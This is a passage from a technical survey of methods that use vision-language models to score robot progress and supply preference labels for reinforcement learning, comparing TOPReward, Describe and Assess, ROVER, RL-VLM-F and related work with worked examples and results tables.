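With Qwen3-VL-8B, TOPReward beat GVL on all 33 datasets. The mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between predicted and true scores, also fell from 0.396 to 0.163. Some of that improvement probably comes from the scaling, which makes TOPReward's scores reach both 0 and 1 somewhere in each video. True progress does the same in a successful demonstration, but GVL's percentages may not. The larger Qwen model was slightly better on one benchmark and clearly worse on the other, so using a bigger model doesn't reliably improve TOPReward.

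The Molmo2-8B results support the view that having to write numbers holds open models back. GVL's average VOC with this model was exactly 0.000 on most of the 33 datasets, and its MAE was 0.500, which is about the error from predicting 0 for every frame when true progress rises evenly from 0 to 1. The model was probably giving every frame the same score, or giving answers the program couldn't use, rather than putting the frames in the wrong order. The same model produced a useful signal when it didn't have to write anything.

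VOC can overstate how well TOPReward tracks progress, because each cut of the video is longer than the one before and the score could rise with length alone. Chen and colleagues tested whether the instruction matters by pairing the 150 successful recordings with instructions from other tasks, which lowered the average raw score from −1.68 to −5.04. The score therefore depends on more than length, but length may still contribute to its rise within each video.

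### Why the result reverses on Gemini

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, GVL was ahead on 24 of the 33 datasets and on all four parts of ManiRewardBench. Chen and colleagues suspect that the chat format is the cause. Google's interface wraps every prompt in markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. "True" would otherwise continue the sentence "The answer is:", but the markers make the model start a new reply, which could open in many other ways.

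Open models can run with or without the markers, so Chen and colleagues tested the markers' effect on three parts of ManiRewardBench. Adding them lowered the average VOC from 0.945 to 0.500 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.652 to 0.523 for Molmo2-8B. These drops make the explanation plausible, but it remains unproven for Gemini because outside researchers can't run that model without the markers.

Later tests suggest that the problem goes beyond one company's interface. On short simulated pick-and-place videos, Hu and colleagues found that TOPReward reached a VOC of only 0.452 with Qwen3.6-27B, a newer open model, compared with 0.930 with Qwen3-VL-8B. They had tried other prompts and chat formats with the newer model, and had switched its reasoning mode on and off. Memmel and colleagues found that TOPReward ranked attempts less well with more capable models, and they report that token probabilities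 are unavailable for Gemini 3. Anyone who changes the model behind TOPReward should therefore test it again.

### Telling successes from failures

Chen and colleagues use a more elaborate score to judge whether an attempt succeeded. At each cut of the video, they subtract the log-probability of "False" from that of "True". They then average the differences over the last three cuts and subtract the average over the first three. Suppose the differences for the six-frame drawer video are −4.0, −3.5, −3.0, −1.0, 0 and 1.0. The last three average 0 and the first three average −3.5, so the score is 3.5.

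In a further request, Chen and colleagues show the model the whole video, ask whether the robot completed the task, and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They standardise this result and the earlier one, subtracting each one's mean over all the tested attempts and dividing by its standard deviation, then add the two.

They tested this on 150 successful and 129 failed attempts and report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. Qwen3-VL-32B reached 0.965 and Qwen3-VL-8B reached 0.939, compared with 0.930 for the trained reward model Robometer. Using GVL's VOC as the success score gave only 0.728, but that was with Qwen3-VL-8B, on which GVL barely works.

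These are strong results for models with no reward training. But the standardisation requires a batch of attempts, so the method as tested ranks attempts against each other. To accept or reject a single new attempt, a user would have to set a threshold from earlier recordings.

### A model that rewarded pixel change

Describe and Assess starts from a different failure. In April 2026, Memmel and colleagues gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked for a reward at each time step for "unfolding the shirt". The model's reasoning contained a short program that measured how much the pixels changed between consecutive frames and rescaled the results to between 0 and 1. Such a program rewards any movement, including the opposite of what was instructed.

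Memmel and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They attribute it to training on human feedback, which makes models unlikely to challenge a user's assumptions. The shirt is a single example, and it doesn't fit the label very well because the program never checked the shirt's state. Their broader tests are better evidence. When they paired videos with instructions for other tasks, every method without reward training except Describe and Assess still reported progress.

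### Describing first, scoring afterwards

Describe and Assess divides the work into three requests that share no context, and the information left out of each request is as important as the information included.

1. **List the objects.** The model gets the video and the instruction and lists the objects in the scene, including those that have nothing to do with the task. For the drawer video, the list might contain the gripper and the upper, middle and lower drawers.
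2. **Describe the video.** The model gets the frames and the list, but not the instruction. It describes the first and last frames, then every frame in turn, including the robot's motion and its distance from the objects. The prompt warns that the robot is imperfect and forbids guesses about what it is trying to do.
3. **Write a success criterion and score.** The model gets the instruction and the descriptions, but no images. It first writes down what the scene would look like if the task were fully complete. It then gives each description a percentage measured against that criterion.

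In symbols, with $E$ for the listing request, $D$ for the description and $A$ for the assessment,

$$r_{1:T} = A\big(l,\; D(o_{1:T},\, E(o_{1:T}, l))\big).$$

The method typically uses about eight frames, and straight lines between the scores fill in the rest of the video.

Suppose the robot opens the upper drawer by mistake instead of the middle one. A model given the instruction while describing the video might easily write that the gripper is pulling the middle drawer. Without the instruction, it should write that the upper drawer slides out and the middle one stays closed, because nothing in its prompt favors the middle drawer. Under the scoring prompt, one object can't count as another just because it could play the same role, so the correct score is 0 throughout.

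Because the instruction is hidden from the model, it may write only that the gripper opens "a drawer", and the scoring step then can't tell which drawer. The object list solves this problem. It includes irrelevant objects so that it doesn't reveal the task, but in a scene with one block and one bowl, the task would probably still be easy to guess.

Written criteria can produce quite fine-grained scores when the important quantity is easy to describe. In one test, the robot had to pour exactly 16 g of coffee beans and stopped at 14.8 g. The final score was 92, close to the 92.5% of the target weight that it had poured. In another, the robot touched a lamp's switch without turning the lamp on. The score rose to 30, wavered as the arms moved, and ended at 0 with the lamp still off. The final 0 is correct, but the 30 for touching the switch is arbitrary, as any other partial credit would be.

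The method works less well when words are too coarse to capture progress. The scores at 18 mm and 36 mm would differ only if the description mentioned how far the drawer had moved, and Memmel and colleagues name precise distances as a weakness. Errors in the description also carry into the score, because the scoring step has no images to correct them with. This is a real risk, since many of the events in GVL's frame descriptions never happened.

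### Which parts of the method help

Memmel and colleagues tested the parts separately with Gemini 3.7 Flash on RBM-EVAL-OOD, a set of good, mediocre and failed attempts. They used a version of Kendall's correlation over pairs of attempts, where 1 means the final scores put every pair in the right order.

| Success criterion | Description without the instruction | Object list | Kendall's correlation |
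|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.486 |
| yes | no | no | 0.561 |
| no | yes | no | 0.343 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.546 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.457 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.626 |

Hiding the instruction makes the results much worse unless the model also gets the object list. The full method adds 0.14 to the plain prompt, and asking for a success criterion alone adds about half of that. (The paper's text gives gains of 0.18 for the criterion and 0.26 for the full method, which don't match its table.) Someone who already scores videos with a single prompt could add the criterion with almost no extra effort.

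Choosing by VOC would have favored the wrong method on RBM-EVAL-OOD, where the plain prompt had a VOC of 0.950 and Describe and Assess only 0.885. The plain prompt also had the higher VOC (0.962 against 0.914) on D&A-Bench, a set of 54 attempts at 14 tasks that Memmel and colleagues recorded, but it was much worse at ranking attempts, with a Kendall's correlation of 0.44 against 0.67. As with unshuffled GVL, scores that rise regardless of what the robot does get a high VOC.

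### Stronger base models

Memmel and colleagues ran Describe and Assess with 28 models from four families, using price as a rough measure of capability. They found that it generally ranked attempts better with more capable models. GVL also improved, but much more slowly. The table shows Kendall's correlations on RBM-EVAL-OOD for four Gemini models. The last column is for a lower reasoning setting, at which the model writes less before answering.

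| Base model | Plain prompt | Describe and Assess | Describe and Assess, less reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.280 | 0.379 | 0.418 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.278 | 0.407 | 0.478 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.499 | 0.517 | 0.609 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.515 | 0.620 | 0.591 |

Three of the four models gave better results with less reasoning, so extra computation is unlikely to explain the method's advantage. At the normal setting, the advantage over the plain prompt varies from 0.02 to 0.13 with no clear pattern.

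Two of the newest models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, had the best results, at 0.734 and 0.714. But plain prompts also work better on stronger models. On Gemini 4 Argon, the plain prompt did about as well as Describe and Assess. Because the method still helped a good deal on their own D&A-Bench, Memmel and colleagues suspect that Google trained this model on the test data. On RoboRewardBenchmark, where models grade the end of each attempt from 1 to 5, GPT-6 Astra with Describe and Assess had an MAE of 0.63. The older GPT-5.5 reached the same figure with a plain prompt and its reasoning set very high. The method clearly helps mid-range models, but with the strongest ones a plain prompt is worth testing first.

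With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Describe and Assess costs about 3.5 cents and takes 24 seconds per video. A thousand rollouts would cost around $35 and take six to seven hours if processed one after another.

### ROVER: one subtask at a time

Eight frames can be too few for a task with many steps. ROVER, a method from Schroeder and colleagues, processes three frames at a time and can cover far more than eight in total.

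The model works through the video in order. It describes each frame, then either gives a completion percentage or names a new subtask. Naming a subtask opens a new prompt that starts from the current frame. When the subtask is complete, its last frame and description go back to the prompt that started it, and that prompt continues from there. The method is recursive because a subtask can open further subtasks in the same way.

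For the drawer, the model might list two subtasks, "grasp the handle" and "pull the drawer out". At frame 5, the prompt for the second subtask contains frame 3 (where the subtask began), frame 4 (the previous frame), and frame 5 itself. Frames 3 and 4 come with their descriptions and scores. If the model estimates that the pull is 67% complete, ROVER divides that by the number of subtasks and adds 50% for the completed grasp, which gives about 83%.

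The short window seems to provide much of the benefit that shuffling provides in GVL. In simulated kitchens, a version of ROVER with the window but no subtasks matched or beat GVL on short tasks such as switching on an appliance. Splitting the task into subtasks helped further on tasks with several steps, such as picking up an object and then placing it. ROVER's total computation grows in proportion to the length of the video, while methods that process all the frames together need computation that grows with the square of the length. Unlike GVL, ROVER lost little accuracy when the number of frames per video rose from 30 to 240.

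Unlike GVL's scores, ROVER's also reflected failure, following the frame number less closely as the share of random movement in a video increased. With Gemini 1.5 Pro on real recordings, ROVER raised the average VOC from 0.46 to 0.72 on the Bridge dataset and from about 0 to 0.55 on DROID.

ROVER's main weakness is how it splits a task into subtasks. Schroeder and colleagues warn that an unnecessary or invalid subtask can make the scores misrepresent progress on the real task. Such errors can change the score a lot because of how it is calculated. In the drawer task, the robot gets half the credit at once if the model wrongly reports that the gripper is holding the handle.

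### The Agentic Reward System: checking the evidence

To handle long videos, Hu and colleagues' Agentic Reward System (ARS) lets the model request any stretch of the video, set how densely to sample it, and crop the picture. One agent, meaning a model that works through a task by calling tools, proposes a timeline of events in the video. A second agent, which can be the same model in a fresh context, must check each proposed event against new footage from inside the event and from just before and after it. If it revises an event, it must check that event again. A supporting program enforces these rules and rejects any claim whose evidence doesn't cover the whole event.

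The checking agent draws the progress curve only after this. It assigns values to stretches of the video, and the values may rise, stay flat or fall. Failed attempts do not raise the score, and setbacks lower it. A tool reports sudden jumps so that the agent can compare them with the footage.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated robot that had to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it. The robot turned the knob, accidentally switched the stove off again, and then placed the pot. The ARS curve falls when the stove goes off and rises again as the pot reaches the burner. The checking agent also moved the estimated start of the knob-turning from frame 95 to frame 46. Human inspection put the start at frame 56, so the check cut the error from 39 frames to 10.

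Later footage can clarify what happened earlier. For instance, a grasp that looks firm may turn out to have failed when the gripper lifts and the object stays on the table. Using later footage helps with accuracy, but ARS needs the finished recording to do so.

The procedure makes a large difference even with the same model. On short videos of about 32 frames, Qwen3.6-27B had a VOC of 0.995 with ARS and 0.637 with a single GVL-style prompt. The single prompt did better on these videos with the frames in order than with them shuffled. On long simulated tasks averaging 390 frames, the single prompt gave mostly flat scores, with no change in progress over 95% of ten-step stretches when the frames were in order and about 70% when they were shuffled. But Hu and colleagues gave the model every frame, far more than GVL normally uses. Much of ARS is unnecessary for short videos, where versions without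 the checking step, or without both checking and zooming, had almost the same VOC. The full procedure helped only on long tasks, where it led to better-trained policies.

### Which way of asking fits which job

| Method | What the model must provide | Calls per video | Can it score an unfinished rollout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVL | Numbers in text | 1 | Only by repeating the request |
| TOPReward | Token probabilities | 1 per cut | Yes, with raw scores |
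| Describe and Assess | Descriptions and numbers in text | 3 | Only by repeating all three requests |
| ROVER | Descriptions and numbers in text | At least 1 per frame | Partly, since the number of subtasks may change |
| ARS | Text and reliable tool use | About 25 for 390 frames | No |

For many users, the choice depends on whether they can access the model's probabilities. TOPReward suits people who run an open model on their own machines, where they can leave out the chat markers and each call produces only one token. Describe and Assess works with any model that answers prompts, including commercial models that don't expose their probabilities. ARS needs a model that can keep track of the procedure while using tools. Qwen3-VL-4B failed to finish the procedure in every run, while the newer Qwen3.5-4B finished it for all 1,000 short videos and about 99% of the long ones.

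The number of calls depends on how fine a curve the user wants. Hu and colleagues report that scoring every frame with TOPReward took 390 calls and 2.9 million input tokens per video, compared with 25 calls and just under 1 million input tokens for ARS. Scoring the video at only 15 points would take 15 calls, but the curve would miss brief events. ARS also generates about 21,000 tokens per video, which is slow, while TOPReward generates none.

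A method that needs the full video can still be used to train a robot that learns by trial, because the robot can finish an attempt, wait for the scores and update its policy afterwards. Memmel and colleagues used Describe and Assess this way on a real arm. A score during the attempt matters when the robot has to act on it right away, for example by stopping early or trying the handle again. TOPReward's raw score is the most direct option for this, provided that someone has first checked what values successes and failures usually get in recordings from the same robot.

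## Getting preference labels from a model and fitting a reward to them

The methods above ask a VLM how far a robot has got, whereas RL-VLM-F, by Wang and colleagues, asks it which of two images is closer to the goal. RL-VLM-F collects thousands of these answers, called preference labels, while the robot practises. It fits a reward function to them and trains the policy on that function, so the robot gets a reward at every step even though the VLM never gives a numerical score.

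### Where the method comes from

Researchers first developed this approach using labels from people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed people pairs of one-to-two-second clips from simulated robots and Atari games and asked which was better. A neural network learned a reward function from the answers, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trained agents on that reward. With 700 labels per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the benchmark's true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 labels in under an hour, though a reward for backflips would be hard to write by hand.

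People judged less than 1% of the robot's experience, but they were still the bottleneck. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and an experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of someone's time. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues estimated that labelling cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while computing cost $25. RL-VLM-F allows up to 20,000 labels in a single training run on its drawer task, which would take a person 17 to 28 hours at three to five seconds per label.

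Labeling also has to continue throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start, the reward function captured only part of the task, because the policy later reached situations that nobody had judged. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played the same rally over and over.

### One cycle of RL-VLM-F

For a new task, the user writes only a short goal, such as "to open the drawer". The policy and the reward function both start random, and the following cycle repeats.

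1. **Practise.** The robot acts under its current policy, and the program stores every camera image along with the robot's situation and action.
2. **Sample two images.** The program picks them at random from everything stored so far. They may come from different attempts, for instance one with the drawer at 18 mm and one from a later attempt with the drawer at 36 mm.
3. **Ask for a written comparison.** The VLM describes each image and then any difference between them in terms of achieving the goal.
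4. **Ask for a label.** A second request contains the text of the first answer but no images. The VLM replies 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, and −1 if the text is unsure or there is no difference.
5. **Drop the −1 pairs.** They have already cost two requests each, but the reward function doesn't learn from them.
6. **Fit the reward function** to all the labels collected so far.
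7. **Relabel old experience.** The program recomputes the reward of every stored step with the updated function.
8. **Continue training the policy** on the new rewards.

In the drawer task, the program requests 40 labels from the VLM after every 4,000 steps of practice, far fewer requests than asking about every step would take. The fitted reward function is a small image network that runs on the user's machine, so it can score every step at almost no cost.

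The relabelling step comes from *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), the algorithm RL-VLM-F builds on. PEBBLE uses an off-policy training algorithm, which keeps learning from old experience instead of discarding it. This greatly reduces the practice needed, but the stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward function changes. Suppose the program stored an image of the drawer at 36 mm with a reward of −0.2 early on, and the current function gives the same image 0.8. Without relabelling, the policy would learn from both rewards. Relabelling requires no new labels, and Lee and colleagues found that it improved performance significantly in a test with a simulated four-legged robot.

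*PEBBLE* also starts with a period of exploration in which the robot earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. A robot that only twitches at random produces images that all look alike, and neither a person nor a VLM can usefully compare them.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To fit a reward function to choices, the program needs a rule that turns two rewards into a prediction about which image the VLM will choose. RL-VLM-F uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For images $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$ and a reward function $r_\psi$ with adjustable parameters $\psi$, the predicted probability that the VLM chooses $\sigma^1$ is

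$$P_\psi[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp r_\psi(\sigma^1)}{\exp r_\psi(\sigma^0) + \exp r_\psi(\sigma^1)}.$$

For clips, the formula uses the sum of each clip's rewards. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

The fitting procedure adjusts $\psi$ to minimise the loss

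$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\psi[\sigma^{+} \succ \sigma^{-}]\big],$$

where $\sigma^{+}$ is the image that the VLM chose, $\sigma^{-}$ is the other image of the pair, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all labelled pairs. In words, the loss for a pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the VLM's actual choice.

Suppose the current reward function gives 0.8 to the image with the drawer at 36 mm and 0.3 to the image with it at 18 mm. The predicted probability that the VLM chooses the 36 mm image is

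$$\frac{e^{0.8}}{e^{0.8} + e^{0.3}} = \frac{2.23}{2.23 + 1.35} \approx 0.62.$$

If the VLM's label agrees with the prediction, the loss is $-\ln 0.62 \approx 0.48$. If the VLM chose the 18 mm image, the loss is $-\ln 0.38 \approx 0.97$. A function that gave both images the same reward would predict 0.5 and have a loss of 0.69 with either label.

The loss also determines how strongly each label changes the rewards. A label that agrees with the prediction pushes the two rewards apart with a strength of 0.38, which is one minus the predicted probability. A label that disagrees pushes them together with a strength of 0.62. This larger effect helps correct a wrong reward function, but it also makes wrong labels more harmful. If the VLM chooses the 36 mm image in 62% of such comparisons, the pushes cancel out on average and the gap stays at 0.5.

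One network scores all the images, so each adjustment also changes the rewards of similar images. A few thousand labels can therefore produce a reward for images that the VLM was never given.

### No zero point and no fixed scale

Only the difference between the two rewards affects the prediction. Rewards of 100.8 and 100.3 would also give 0.62, so the labels can't determine where zero lies. A reward of 0.8 does not mean that the drawer is 80% open, and no particular value marks success. If the robot has never opened the drawer beyond 30 mm, the images at 30 mm get the highest rewards.

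A missing zero point does little harm when every attempt lasts equally long, because adding a constant to the reward at each step changes every attempt's return by the same amount. It matters if attempts end as soon as the drawer is open, because a robot that gets a positive reward at every step could earn more by holding the drawer just short of 54 mm than by finishing. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by shifting and scaling the learned rewards to have an average of zero and a constant spread. They also removed early endings from their tasks, though mainly because an early ending can reveal what the task is.

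The size of the reward gap between two images reflects how consistently the VLM chooses one over the other, not how many millimetres the drawers differ by. If the VLM chooses the wider-open drawer eight times in ten, the gap settles at about 1.39, whether the difference is 18 mm or 5 mm. If it chooses the same image every time, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the labels put no upper limit on it.

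RL-VLM-F's reward network can only output values between −1 and 1, so the largest possible reward gap between two images is 2, which corresponds to a preference probability of 0.88. Two pairs of images can therefore have the same gap even though one pair shows much more progress than the other. The reward should rise as the drawer opens, but not necessarily evenly.

### The 2024 experiments

Wang and colleagues tested RL-VLM-F in simulation on seven tasks, with five training runs each. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, opening a drawer, pushing a soccer ball into a goal, sweeping a cube into a hole, folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling it. Gemini Pro, Google's model from late 2023, labelled six tasks. It did poorly on cloth folding, so the team used OpenAI's GPT-4V to label that task.

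They compared it with several other rewards:

- a raw VLM score, for which the same model rated single images from 0 to 1 and a reward function learned to reproduce the ratings
- similarity between image and text, from CLIP and BLIP-2
- RoboCLIP, which compares a video of the attempt with the task description (on three tasks only)
- ground-truth preferences, meaning labels computed from the benchmark's own reward

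RL-VLM-F outperformed the raw score and all the similarity methods on every task. It matched or beat ground-truth preferences on every task except cloth folding, where a usage quota on GPT-4V limited it to 500 labels. It beat them on cube sweeping, probably because the benchmark's reward also gives credit for an unnecessary grasp.

The fitted rewards were noisy along an expert's attempt, with many small dips. In the drawer and soccer tasks, they were still highest when the task was furthest along, which was enough for the policy to learn.

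The written comparison in step 3 also helped. When Wang and colleagues asked for the label directly in a single request, success was lower on three of the four tasks they tried.

### How often the labels are right

Wang and colleagues checked the VLM's labels against the benchmark's reward and grouped the pairs into ten levels by how much the two images differed in true progress. On every task, correct labels outnumbered wrong ones. Accuracy generally rose with the difference, while wrong answers and "no difference" answers became rarer. The trend was clearest for the pole, the drawer and the soccer ball. A closed drawer and one open 54 mm are easy to tell apart, but drawers at 30 and 36 mm are not. (Some of the apparent errors on the cube task may be the benchmark's, given the flaw in its reward.)

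So the mistakes are concentrated on similar images, and this can matter more than their number. Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback*, took correct labels for a simulated drawer task and deliberately flipped some of them. They then trained policies on recordings of random movements. When they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, the policy still opened the drawer 99% of the time. When they made flips more likely for similar images, it never did. (The second test may also have flipped more labels overall.)

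Even random label errors sometimes hurt performance. With recordings from a half-trained policy, randomly flipping a quarter of the labels gave a success rate of 52%, compared with 95% for the true reward.

### Conditions that helped

The 2024 results depended on several choices that made the VLM's task easier. In the drawer, soccer and cube tasks, Wang and colleagues made the robot transparent to focus the VLM on the object. They also moved the camera so that the object was near the centre of the image, and started the gripper close to the object.

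With an invisible arm, the first three frames of the drawer video would look the same, since the drawer doesn't move until frame 4. The VLM's labels can't reflect whether the gripper has reached the handle, so the reward stays flat until the robot happens to move the drawer. Starting the gripper near the handle makes that movement much more likely. On a real robot, software would have to paint the arm out of each image, which Wang and colleagues suggest but did not test.

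A single image also had to be enough to judge progress. This works for a drawer, but it would not show whether a robot is walking well or which way an object is moving. Christiano and colleagues found that people's judgements of single frames were much less useful than judgements of short clips, and that matching the results would have taken significantly more comparisons. Lee and colleagues also got better results with longer clips. (Later methods draw the robot's path onto the image, which puts some of the motion back.)

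The simulator gave the policy the exact positions of the gripper and the objects, and only the reward function used images. The experiments therefore show that a VLM can replace a hand-written reward, but not that a robot can learn these tasks from a camera alone.

### Why comparing can be easier than scoring

To score images consistently, a person or model has to apply the same scale every time, whereas comparing two images requires no scale because the second image serves as the reference. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested how often people make errors with each method. For each of seven tasks, they recruited 100 online workers and randomly assigned each one either to estimate numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. They then converted the estimates into comparisons and counted how many were wrong. The table shows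 four of the tasks.

| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when estimating | Median time, comparing | Median time, estimating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Age of people in photos | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Comparing was more accurate on all seven tasks, though sometimes only slightly. Some of the time saved may come from giving one answer per pair instead of two.

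A comparison provides at most one bit of information, while a score out of 100 can provide more. Shah and colleagues conclude that comparisons are better only when their error rate is low enough to make up for this. They recommend first trying both on a few items with known answers. The same check would work for a VLM, using a few dozen images of a drawer with a ruler beside it.

Recent tests of models as judges outside robotics also support comparing answers over scoring them individually. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) found that VLMs evaluated images and text most reliably through pairwise comparison and least reliably by scoring a single answer. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a language model that scored answers one at a time gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. Asking it to compare them directly revealed differences that the scores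 had missed. The paper also warns that comparisons can amplify a judge's biases, depending on the task and the prompt.

Identical scores are a serious problem for a robot's reward. They probably explain why the reward that Wang and colleagues fitted to raw scores in the drawer task stayed at zero. Fitting minimised the squared error between predicted and given scores, and when nearly all the given scores are zero, predicting close to zero every time gives a small error.

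Comparisons make this kind of collapse less likely. Every pair kept after step 5 has a winner and a loser, and a constant reward gives a loss of 0.69 on each pair. The network can lower this loss only by giving the two images different rewards.

### The case for coarse ratings

In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) have the VLM rate each image or clip on a short scale, such as "bad", "average" and "good", rather than compare pairs. They argue that each comparison carries little information and requires the model to process two images or clips instead of one. When the two are equally bad, the VLM may invent a difference, and if it correctly reports none, the program discards the pair.

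The comparison used Gemini 1.5 Pro and gave both approaches the same number of queries. RL-VLM-F did about as well as the rating method at opening a drawer, but clearly worse on the soccer and cube tasks. It almost completely failed in a simulated household with 20 tasks, where it had only about 75 labels per task. These results also come from the rating method's developers, who did three training runs per task.

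Ratings also caused problems. Early in training, nearly everything the robot does is "bad", and a reward function fitted in the usual way tends to predict "bad" for everything, much like the raw scores that collapsed to zero. Luu and colleagues had to include every rating level in each batch of training data, and they changed the loss to tolerate wrong ratings. Two or three levels worked better than four.

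There is good evidence that comparisons beat fine-grained scores of single images, but not that they beat two- or three-level ratings. With only a few dozen labels per task, these ratings look like the better choice.

### A rerun with a 2026 model

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, repeated RL-VLM-F using GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning turned off. They chose this recent OpenAI model partly for its low cost. They also tested a version that asks for the label in a single request. They were mainly interested in having the model rank several images at once, but the pairwise results are also informative. The table gives average success rates over five training runs. The oracle is a baseline with access to the simulator's ground truth.

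| Source of the reward | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-VLM-F, two requests per pair | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| One request per pair | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Oracle | 86% | 100% | 88% |

The drawer task is essentially solved, but the other two are far from solved. The oracle had the same amount of practice, so the gap must come from the reward. One possible cause is that the program requested only 728 labels per run, while the original experiments allowed up to 20,000.

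The second request no longer gives a clear benefit. The single-request version did as well or better on two of the three tasks, and the standard errors on the door and button tasks, between 12 and 21 percentage points, are too large to tell the two versions apart. With a current model, it makes sense to start with one request per pair, which halves the cost.

The setup still mattered, as it had in 2024. Katkuri and colleagues again made the robot transparent and chose a special camera position for each task. They had to try various tasks and camera settings before finding ones that worked, so the three tasks in the table are a favourable selection. The models had particular trouble with grasping, and with the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, no policy succeeded even at a simple reaching task.

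### Dressing a person's arm

Venkataraman and colleagues were the first to use the method on a real robot, which pulled one sleeve of a garment up to a person's shoulder. Learning this by trial and error on people would be slow and risky, so they trained the robot offline, using only recordings of 485 attempts, including failures, from an earlier study with human participants. GPT-4o labelled 4,000 pairs of images from these recordings. The researchers fitted a reward function to the labels once, then trained the policy on the recordings with the resulting rewards added.

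The VLM judged ordinary photographs, but the reward function took point clouds (sets of 3D points from a depth camera) as input. This works because each label applies to a pair of moments in the recordings, so any sensor data from those moments can replace the photographs.

The researchers tested the policy on a manikin and on a second robot arm that stood in for a human arm, with five trials for each of three garments. They compared it with a policy trained to imitate the same recordings. Both policies covered about 90% of the manikin's arm. On the robot arm, whose shape differed more from the arms of the people in the recordings, the new policy covered 83% on average and the imitation policy covered 32%.

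This result doesn't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of using reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Venkataraman and colleagues separated the two in a simulated drawer test, where they trained one set of policies with the fitted reward and another with the same constant reward at every step.

| Recordings come from | Fitted reward | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random movements | 91% | 19% |
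| A half-trained policy | 85% | 84% |
| An expert policy | 99% | 100% |

The labels helped a lot when the recordings were poor and hardly at all when they were decent, so a team with good demonstrations may gain little from collecting them.

GPT-4o made several kinds of mistakes on the dressing images. From some camera angles, it overlooked the robot's grip on the garment and concluded that the person was already dressed. Early in an attempt, the changes in the cloth were often too subtle for it to judge. It once described a hanger that wasn't there. Its choices were also unreliable when the two images came from neighbouring moments, as expected from the accuracy tests in simulation.

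## Coping with wrong and uninformative preference labels

RL-VLM-F drops pairs on which the VLM reports no difference, but this works only if the model gives that answer when it should. Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, used GPT-5 to compare videos of a walking robot and observed that VLMs tend to be overconfident and rarely choose "Can't decide". When the model can't tell two videos apart but picks one anyway, the label is close to random.

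A robot that is still learning produces many similar attempts, so such pairs are common. As in the tests of RL-VLM-F, VLM labels in *PRIMT* (2025) were generally less accurate when two attempts were hard to tell apart by eye. The images may also not show the difference at all. For example, if two attempts both end with the middle drawer 54 mm open, their last frames are the same even if one was a smooth pull and the gripper slipped off the handle three times in the other. Even when the scenes themselves differ, a flat image from a fixed camera can lose information needed for a correct label, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out.

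### Which attempt comes first

The label can also depend on which attempt the model sees first. *Event2Reward* (2026) measured this on robot videos, using a model trained to compare successful and failed attempts at the same task. The model chose the same video in both orders for 92.8% of pairs. It was right 92.6% of the time when the successful attempt came first and 99.3% when it came second. These figures imply that the model was wrong in both orders for only about one pair in 200, so comparing each pair again with the videos swapped would have exposed nearly all the errors.

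General-purpose models can be much less stable, though most of the measurements come from outside robotics. *AesRM* (2026) reports that a general reward model for generated video reversed its preference on 29.9% of pairs in one test set and 10.4% in another. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model picking the best of several images chose the first one in 44.8% of requests, where an even spread would give 27.8%. Replacing the labels A, B, C and D with arbitrary codes didn't remove the bias, so the position itself was the cause. The direction of the bias also varies between models, since the robot model favoured the second position. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of language-model judges, reports that position matters most when the candidates are close in quality. VLM labels are already weakest on those pairs.

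The simplest precaution is to assign the two videos to positions at random, as *R2S-Eval* (2026) does when comparing robot policies. This stops position bias from consistently favouring one policy, but individual labels can still be wrong. A more thorough check is to query the model twice, reversing the order of the videos the second time. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) marks pairs with conflicting answers as inconsistent, then discards them or analyses them separately. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) combines the judgements from both orders, and its prompt also tells the model to analyse the second video before the first.

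Discarding conflicting pairs wastes some usable information. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, instead add up the strength of the two answers. If $\ell_1$ is the log-odds in favour of image $x$ when it comes first, and $\ell_2$ the log-odds when it comes second, the margin is

$$m(x, y) = \ell_1 + \ell_2,$$

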